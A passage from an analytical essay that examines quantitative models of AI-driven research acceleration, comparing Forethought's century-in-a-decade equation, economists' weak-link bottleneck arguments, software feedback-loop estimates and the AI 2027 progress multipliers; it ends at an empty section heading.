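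The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that the world has already added a great many researchers, and that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation. Forethought's equation accounts for the first point through beta, but it has no term for the barriers that slow adoption.

### When thinking is not enough

The equation treats research as pure thinking, but research also needs microscopes, test animals, pilot plants and people to run them, and AI supplies none of these directly. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, researchers need thinking and equipment in fixed proportions. Between zero and 1, more thinking helps only up to a limit. At 1 or above, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment.

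Suppose thinking and equipment have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5. If today's amount of each is 1, then:

effective research = 1 / (0.5 / thinking + 0.5 / equipment)

With ten times the thinking and the same equipment, effective research rises to 1.8 times its starting level. With a million times the thinking, it almost doubles, which is the limit. Since lambda is 0.75, doubling effective research speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.7. A decade with unlimited thinking would then bring less than 14 years of progress.

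The same problem can arise within a researcher's mental work if AI can do most of it but not all. According to Benjamin Jones (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how far AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the work back.

Researchers can reduce the third effect by moving to tasks that AI cannot do. If AI did half of all research tasks at unlimited speed, and every human researcher switched to the other half, effective research would rise fourfold at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did 90% of the tasks, it would rise a hundredfold, because each remaining task would have ten times as many people and those tasks would be only a tenth of the total.

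In Forethought's equation, a fourfold rise in research yields about 20 years of progress in a decade, and a hundredfold rise yields 78. A full century requires AI to do about 94% of research tasks. These figures assume that researchers can switch to whatever tasks AI can't do, even if that means a mathematician has to persuade a hospital to share its data. Still, AI doesn't have to do every task for progress to become very fast.

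### Weak links in the economy

Economists have studied this problem mostly for the economy as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on William Baumol's observation that farming and manufacturing have shrunk as a share of the economy partly because they became far more productive, while slow-improving services have taken their place. Growth therefore depends less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". The paper also allows for explosive growth if AI completely automates the production of both goods and ideas.

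Charles Jones, who co-wrote it, has since made such "weak links" central to his view of AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he accepts that automating intelligence could well speed up economic growth. But he notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, and people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

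*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports Jones's historical evidence. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the idea. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of costs, and machines become infinitely good at them, output rises by a factor of:

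(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1%. Mental work that people could do remotely makes up perhaps a third, and unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 19%. This is a one-off gain from cheaper mental work, and it leaves out any new technology that the work might produce.

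Jones and Tonetti have a second model in which automation also speeds up research. Its equation for new ideas is almost the same as Forethought's, with lambda at 1 and beta at 3, and it draws on the same study by Bloom and colleagues. So the two sides agree about how quickly ideas get harder to find, but disagree about what goes into research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, and the tasks that still need people hold it back.

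The results depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Ten times the usual growth in income would be 20% a year, about twice the rate this fast case reaches in 2040.

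These simulations are weaker evidence against a century of progress in a decade than they first appear. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in which years, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

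More importantly, both simulations extrapolate from past rates of automation. Forethought's decade begins with AI systems that can do the work of every human researcher, and neither simulation starts there. The slow case will therefore seem irrelevant to a reader who expects such systems by 2035, but sensible to one who expects them in 2080.

Much of the public argument stems from this difference. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' belief in weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and, mainly for that reason, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite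 bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Forethought's replies and its safety margin

Forethought concedes that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but doubts that they would prevent a century of progress in a decade. Its argument that fast fields can make up for slow ones is hard to reconcile with its use of TFP as the measure. When a field becomes extremely productive, its products get cheap and its share of the economy can shrink, as happened with farming. Forethought acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote. If mathematics advanced by a thousand years and medicine by five, TFP might barely reflect the advance in mathematics.

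The reply about better experiments is stronger. If equipment were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing each experiment and analysing the results. AI researchers could also re-examine old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people to run others in parallel until robots could take over.

Forethought doesn't estimate how much this would help, but we can use its equation to calculate how much help is needed. Suppose thinking has a weight of 0.7 and equipment 0.3, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Even with unlimited thinking, achieving a century of progress in a decade would require today's equipment to be about 76 times as productive from the first day.

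Forethought's remaining reply is that AI researchers would have abilities people lack. They could spend the equivalent of a million years on a five-year-old branch of mathematics, master many sciences at once, or stay with one problem for thousands of lifetimes. Forethought also points to Einstein, who reached general relativity through mathematics and thought experiments more than by collecting data. But these are all forms of better thinking, and where equipment is scarce, better thinking helps only as far as it reduces the need for equipment. Astronomers still had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to make the best-known early test of Einstein's theory.

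To be safe, Forethought assumes that bottlenecks multiply the required growth in thinking by ten, from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold over the decade. This factor comes from a version of the equation in which the elasticity is exactly 1. Thinking has a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. With equipment fixed, the required initial jump rises from 21.5-fold to 80-fold, and the growth that follows rises from 40% to 57% a year. Over ten years, thinking must then grow about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold, which is roughly the assumed factor of ten.

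The paper compares this requirement with a ten-billion-fold supply in the conservative scenario, but its table gives ten million, and its estimate of 300 years of progress is based on that figure. The slip doesn't matter, because ten million is still a thousand times the required 10,000.

The choice of elasticity matters far more. The next table uses Forethought's weights and equation but varies the elasticity, holding equipment at today's level. These figures are also a separate calculation.

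| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply effective research | Progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 171 to 183 years (conservative scenario) |
| 0.75 | 37 times | At most 57 years |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | At most 18 years |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | At most 12 years |

Achieving a century of progress in a decade requires an elasticity of at least 0.82. Below that, even an infinite amount of thinking would not be enough.

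Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for research. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is for tasks across the economy, and they cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. At either value, a century of progress in a decade would be impossible with today's equipment. But Jones and Tonetti explain that capital and labour can replace each other more easily once firms have time to change which tasks they automate. Laboratories redesigned around abundant AI might similarly need less equipment for each discovery than they do now.

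Waiting is a separate constraint, as the delays in biology show. Forethought's paper models it in a footnote, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell. The model assumes that extra researchers first take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, until little remains except experiments that must be done one after another. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times as fast, and Forethought admits that its case "no longer seems clear".

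The case is weaker than that because the pace reaches 13-fold only at the end of the decade. It averages about sevenfold, which gives about 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. Including that effect, at Forethought's own value, gives just under 40 years of progress in the conservative scenario and about 53 in the aggressive one.

More equipment would help, but building it takes time too. To illustrate how fast industry might expand, Forethought imagines automated factories that double in number about every two and a half years. If laboratories grew that fast from the first day, the world would have 16 times as much research equipment after ten years. With unlimited thinking and an elasticity of 0.5, the decade would produce roughly 42 years of progress.

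## Models of the feedback loop: when AI progress would feed itself

Forethought's century equation takes the growth of AI research effort as given, but in a software feedback loop that growth depends on what the AI researchers discover. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, asks whether AI systems that can handle the whole development cycle would set off a runaway loop. The answer depends on how quickly easy improvements run out.

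The usual models apply the century equation to AI software instead of the whole economy. A is the software's efficiency, and S is the research effort that goes into improving it. If AI does all the research, S is the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run, which is compute multiplied by efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. Once models can fully replace researchers, the same chips could do the work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten. Doubling the software's efficiency would double that number with no new chips.

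With compute fixed, S rises in proportion to A. As Ord shows, the equation then becomes:

rate of change of A = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows it down by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger than β, meaning the returns ratio λ/β is above 1, then the exponent is above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

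At an exponent of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months, and the equation predicts infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. At an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half years.

Forethought's values for the whole economy, 0.75 and 2.4, give a returns ratio of 0.31 and an exponent of −0.65. Each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last, so if the first took a year, the fourth would take about 31 years. The case for an accelerating loop therefore depends on software being very different from the rest of the economy.

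### Estimates for software

Some evidence suggests that the returns ratio is above 1, the level below which the feedback loop would fade. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who compared progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes a ratio below 1.

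Chan and colleagues use these figures to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, lambda is 1.40 and beta is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

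An average lambda of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models assume lambda is at most 1. If lambda is 1 and the returns ratio is unchanged, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If the ratio is 1.2, it takes about three years. The ratio determines whether the loop accelerates, but the speed depends on the gap between lambda and beta, which is harder to measure.

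Older estimates provide weaker evidence that software is an exception. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Erdil and colleagues and by Eth and Davidson as evidence that past software discoveries alone are not enough to make software progress accelerate. Any acceleration has to come from the extra AI researchers that better software makes possible.

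The historical data also come from a period when computing power grew very quickly. Some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on bigger computers, in which case the returns ratio would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the ratio. Existing estimates also measure the efficiency of training models, whereas the size of the AI workforce depends more directly on the efficiency of running them. Nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

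### The time one turn takes

An exponent above 1 implies that A becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The model must stop matching reality before that date.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose each AI researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers. The rate of change of A is then proportional to A × log A. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A remains finite at every date. The standard equation excludes this possibility because it allows only powers of A, and any power above 1 makes A infinite in finite time.

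Ord's more important point is that an AI system usually has to finish building its successor before the successor can help, whereas the equation treats improvement as continuous. If each generation takes six months, only 20 fit into a decade, so capability would still be finite at the end of it, however much each generation improves on the last.

Reaching infinity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total stays finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers designing faster computers to run on. If the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity. About 12,000 generations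 would still fit into the first decade. For a forecast of the next ten years, the difference between infinite growth and very fast growth may not matter much.

The minimum generation time matters more. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the main technology for making advanced chips could take decades. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can now last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, although nobody knows how much time this can save. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, because the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system.

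*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It measures whether a small improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a larger or smaller improvement in the next cycle. Above 1, improvements grow from cycle to cycle, but by at most that factor each time, even with unlimited research capacity. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a three-month cycle, the effect of an improvement could at most roughly double in a year. A shorter cycle would raise that limit.

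Ord expects AI progress in an explosion to start at its human pace and speed up while generation times fall. Once they can fall no further, he expects much faster but steady exponential growth, which eventually levels off. The phase of rising growth rates could therefore be short even if the total gain is enormous. A feedback loop can also matter without being explosive. If AI made AI research ten times as fast and no faster, each year would bring a decade of AI progress at the human pace.

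An explosion is hard to diagnose from a few years of data. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth would be faster than exponential, but even if the pattern continued forever, capability would never become infinite at any finite date. A returns ratio above 1 today is evidence that progress will accelerate, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

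### How strong the loop is now

The simplest models start with AI doing all the research. Cunningham and eight colleagues study how strong the feedback loop is while people still do much of the research. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that they want to know whether to expect AI progress to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, the loop's strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly, for example by making later improvements harder or easier to find. If this direct effect has an elasticity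 of 0.3, the total is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the total is above 1.

For their estimate, they rearrange this condition into three factors:

returns ratio × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

If research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the last two factors multiply to 1 and only the returns ratio is left, as in the simplest model.

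Cunningham and colleagues set the returns ratio at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to improving it have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), on which doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. With these values, acceleration is self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

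Recent gains appear smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI raised productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

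The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and research that also needs computing power does not speed up as much as its engineers do. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2% to 4% a point.

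But the average may also understate how strong the loop is now, because the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine of the 16 points, the loop would already have reached the threshold by the end. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests AI was becoming much more useful to its researchers.

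The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Repeating their calculation with tenfold progress lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% figure, while 1.5-fold progress raises it to about 42%. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the tenfold estimate would reverse it.

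A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If its strength is 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large, and together they add up to twice the original gain. At 9% a point, the loop would have a strength of about 0.56, and algorithmic progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without it, as long as human effort and compute kept growing. AI companies could therefore reach the benchmark of doubling the pace of AI progress without self-sustaining acceleration.

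### Loops through money and other companies

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. In practice, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed the general mathematics for networks in which several kinds of technology and investment support one another. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI and find that the strengths of the software and economic loops add together. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate even though neither could sustain acceleration alone.

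This makes an acceleration more likely, but also slower, because companies have to build chip factories and data centres.

Something similar can happen between companies. In Burtsev's model, a discovery at one laboratory also helps its rivals, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. If two companies' own loops each have a strength of 0.7, and each company gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the pair has a combined strength of 1.1. Measurements inside a single company could therefore fail to show that the whole industry is accelerating.

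### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop requires AI to be good at AI research, but not at medicine, management or anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve at their usual pace.

This could happen because AI research is unusually easy to check. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result is better. Much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check, so Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to spread there first. Biology would probably lag because its experiments are slow. Models can also produce their own practice problems in fields where a computer can mark the answers. In other fields, developers depend on human examples, which may be of little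 use to systems that are already better than people.

Even within AI research, the feedback loop may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process becomes infinitely efficient, training needs half as much compute, so efficiency doubles. Progress then stalls until something improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, if a program already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better code can at most double that speed.

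Rapid gains in narrow capabilities could still lead to broader progress. An AI system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Narrow acceleration is not enough to produce a century of technology in a decade, because the researchers in Forethought's model have to advance every field.

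### Whether experiments would stop the loop

AI companies use a great deal of computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to experiments and other development work. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, companies might have millions of ideas and be unable to test most of them.

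The outcome depends partly on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a year, each using a tenth of the compute of its largest training run, and its algorithms then become twice as efficient. If the experiments can stay at their present level of capability, each needs half the compute, and the company can run 200. But some ideas work only at large scale, so experiments may have to grow along with the best models. Those models are now trained with twice the effective compute, so an experiment at a tenth of that scale uses as much compute as before, and the company can still run only 100.

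Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and experimental compute, to try to measure how easily each can replace the other. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software feedback loop could not explode if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that compute would be a much weaker obstacle if experiments could stay smaller. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

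In a compute shortage, AI researchers could still find improvements, but adding more researchers would eventually make no difference. At Ho and Whitfill's average beta of about 1, each doubling of efficiency would then take about twice as long as the last, so progress that had looked explosive would keep slowing.

Researchers could probably reduce their need for large experiments. They already use small training runs to predict the performance of much larger ones, and a huge AI workforce could improve these predictions. It could also write more efficient code, choose experiments more carefully, or work on methods that need less testing.

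Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are less encouraging, because the most important past innovation saved far more compute at large scale than at small scale. If this is typical, a loop with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful improvements. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them. A company that could no longer buy more chips would have a strong reason to search for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute, which companies had little reason to do while computing power was growing every year.

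Companies could settle much of this dispute with experiments, which Ho and Whitfill call for in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

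### Naam's sceptical case

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. He argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, and each further gain takes far more resources than the last. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress at its present speed.

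A chart in Naam's essay uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the two estimates are easy to compare. Their figure of 9% per ECI point makes the loop a little more than half as strong as it must be for AI progress to feed itself. With their other values unchanged, Naam's range would mean that AI had multiplied research productivity by only 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points. This is close to the lower end of METR's survey of technical workers, so his estimate is plausible if the survey is a better guide than the reports of Anthropic's engineers. A loop as weak as Naam estimates would eventually make algorithmic progress only about 11% to 25% faster.

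Naam also argues that there is no sign of an acceleration so far. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Burtsev shows that a loop can pass the threshold while its effects still look like ordinary fast progress. More chips or researchers can also speed up progress without making the loop any stronger. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast last year as before, but a loop below the threshold could produce that too.

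Naam's case is less persuasive because the loop has probably strengthened as models have taken over more of the work. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are likely approaching the threshold. Naam also points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

Other sceptics concentrate on what happens as the AI workforce grows. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains, which amounts to a low lambda in the equation. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that self-improvement is real but does not expect it to cause a sudden take-off. These objections would matter most after full automation, when additional researchers would all be copies of AI systems. Ho and Whitfill's data come from human researchers,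 so they can't show how well millions of copies would divide up the work.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essays on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he questions whether it should be at the centre of the AI safety debate, because he expects AI in 2040 to be extraordinarily capable with or without one. It is also unclear how much a feedback loop matters for the century benchmark, since a strong loop might make the benchmark much easier to meet or hardly affect it.

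### What a loop adds to a century in a decade

Forethought's benchmark includes the feedback loop in its aggressive scenario, where research effort grows 25-fold a year, but not in its conservative scenario, where effort grows fivefold a year. In the exact solution of the century equation, the decade brings 658 years of progress with the loop and 279 without it. The calculations below, which are separate from Forethought's, show why the gap is not larger.

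What counts in that solution is the total of S^0.75 over the decade. If research effort starts at 1 and grows by a factor of G each year, then:

total = (G^7.5 − 1) / (0.75 × ln G)

This comes to about 145,000 for fivefold growth and 12.6 billion for 25-fold growth. The aggressive scenario therefore has about 87,000 times as much effective research but only 2.4 times as much progress. Because ideas get harder to find, multiplying total research by ten multiplies the level of technology by only about 2.6, which would take about 77 years at the baseline rate of 1.25% a year. A factor of 87,000 is nearly five tenfold increases, which add up to the difference of 379 years.

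A loop might also produce a short burst instead of ten years of faster growth. The next table assumes the loop multiplies research effort a thousandfold and then stops, after which effort grows fivefold a year, as in the conservative scenario. For simplicity, the table treats the thousandfold gain as immediate, though at Chan and colleagues' estimated pace it would take about a year and a half.

| Research effort | Progress in the decade | Time to the first century of progress |
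|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year, with no loop | 279 years | 5.5 years |
| Jumps a thousandfold, then grows fivefold a year | 452 years | 1.4 years |
| Grows 25-fold a year | 658 years | 3.0 years |

On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade is a cautious benchmark, though not mainly because of the loop, since the conservative scenario already exceeds that benchmark almost threefold. The loop has a larger effect on timing, because even a brief burst could produce the first century of progress within a year and a half. A benchmark that counts only the total after ten years doesn't show whether that century of progress came quickly or was spread evenly over the decade.

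The loop matters more if Forethought's other assumptions are too optimistic. If the number of chips stops growing and better training only slowly reduces the compute needed to run AI, the decade brings as little as 43 years of progress. At that slow rate, a thousandfold gain in training efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 32. If that gain came at the start, the decade would still bring about 120 years of progress, so meeting the benchmark would depend on the loop.

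However, the loop adds almost no progress if experiments and equipment are the bottleneck. With today's equipment, Forethought's weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the decade produces 17.6 years of progress when research effort grows fivefold a year and 18.0 years when it grows 25-fold.

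## Scenarios and forecasts: how many years of AI progress fit into one

A century of progress in a decade is an average rate, so it doesn't show whether a feedback loop is speeding up progress during that decade. If progress starts at the baseline rate and its speed doubles every year, the total after T years is (2^T − 1) / ln 2 baseline years, which reaches 100 after about 6.1 years. If the speed doubles every six months, a century of progress takes about 3.6 years.

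| Speed of progress | Progress after one year | Progress after three years | Time to a century | Speed at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, at ten times the baseline | 10 years | 30 years | 10 years | 10 times |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 years | 10 years | 6.1 years | 70 times |
| Doubles every six months | 2.2 years | 45 years | 3.6 years | 140 times |

With yearly doubling, progress averages only 3.4 times the baseline rate over the first three years, but it reaches a full century's worth about three years after that. Neither kind of doubling could plausibly last a decade, since ten years of the faster one would produce about 756,000 years of progress.

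A "year of progress" means a year of progress in whatever is accelerating, which in the forecasts below is AI, not technology as a whole. Forecasters usually ask how many years of AI progress could fit into one calendar year.

### The progress multiplier in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might advance from 2025 until it reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, although their median dates were later.

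*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, measures this effect with a progress multiplier. The multiplier compares two copies of the same AI company, only one of which may use AI to improve its algorithms. If the company without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. Neither company may add much computing power, so the multiplier covers only software. The company without AI has the staff it would have hired if past growth had continued, rather than today's workforce.

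Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier to each of four milestones. They assume that the first arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
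| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every mental task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

For the first three, the company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best employee.

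A simulation converts years of human work into calendar time. Nineteen years of human work would take nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and about four weeks at 250. Because the multiplier rises between the two milestones, the work takes about 0.3 years.

The three human-only medians add up to 118 years of work, which the forecast fits into 13 months. But these would be unusually slow years, because the imagined researchers never get more chips or colleagues, while real AI companies have had more of both every year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence is also very wide, running from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

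### How they chose the values

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that writing code would go about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next, so the overall gain would be much smaller. They list the ways in which abundant code could save time or computing power:

- concentrating the company's chips on one urgent project at a time (1.5 to 3 times faster)
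- running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times)
- catching bugs and stopping failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times)
- testing more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times)

They then subtract up to a fifth because copies of one system share blind spots. The product is about 5.8, and they settle on 5, which they stress is a guess.

The same method gives 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this because it feels too high, and rely on surveys instead. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for leading companies, whose work needs more computing power. Staff who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. By extrapolation, they are 22% as productive per hour of thought, which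 makes them about 7 times as productive overall (30 × 22%).

They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halve the result for lost diversity, which gives 26. Using the survey's original 60% instead of the adjusted figure would have roughly doubled the answer.

A second survey gave almost the same figure. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. They expected AI progress to speed up by between 1.5 and 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this mean, because about half of AI progress comes from extra training compute, and then multiply by 2.5 for quality. But the five people's estimates for each cause of the speed-up multiply to 14, almost three times their direct answer, so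 the result of such a survey depends heavily on how the interviewer divides up the question.

The two highest multipliers, 250 and 2,000, have the least support. Eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind compared a company staffed entirely by its best researchers with one staffed by average ones. Their median estimates were that the best researchers would make 6.25 times as much progress overall, and 3.25 times as much from better judgement about experiments alone. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further eightfold increase gives 2,000. Both steps assume that differences like those among people continue far above the human range.

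The human-only times involve a similar extrapolation. Suppose the first ten years of research produce an AI equal to an average company researcher, and five more produce one equal to the best. Total research has then grown 1.5-fold. A leap twice as large requires it to grow by 1.5 squared, or 2.25-fold, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes another 19 years. If the step from average to best had taken ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

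Kokotajlo and Lifland also reply to the objection from Amdahl's law, which seems to limit the speed-up to two times if AI cannot shorten a step that takes half of researchers' time. They argue that an AI that chose experiments three times as valuable would triple progress without running any of them faster. This is a good reply for AI research, where many experiments are short, but a weaker one for a five-year drug trial, because even a perfectly chosen trial produces no result until it ends.

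Very large multipliers eventually lose their meaning, because an advanced AI might make discoveries that people could never have made by themselves, and for those the multiplier is infinite. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest treating that figure as a rough average of fields where the multiplier is 1,000 and fields where it is infinite.

### The successor model

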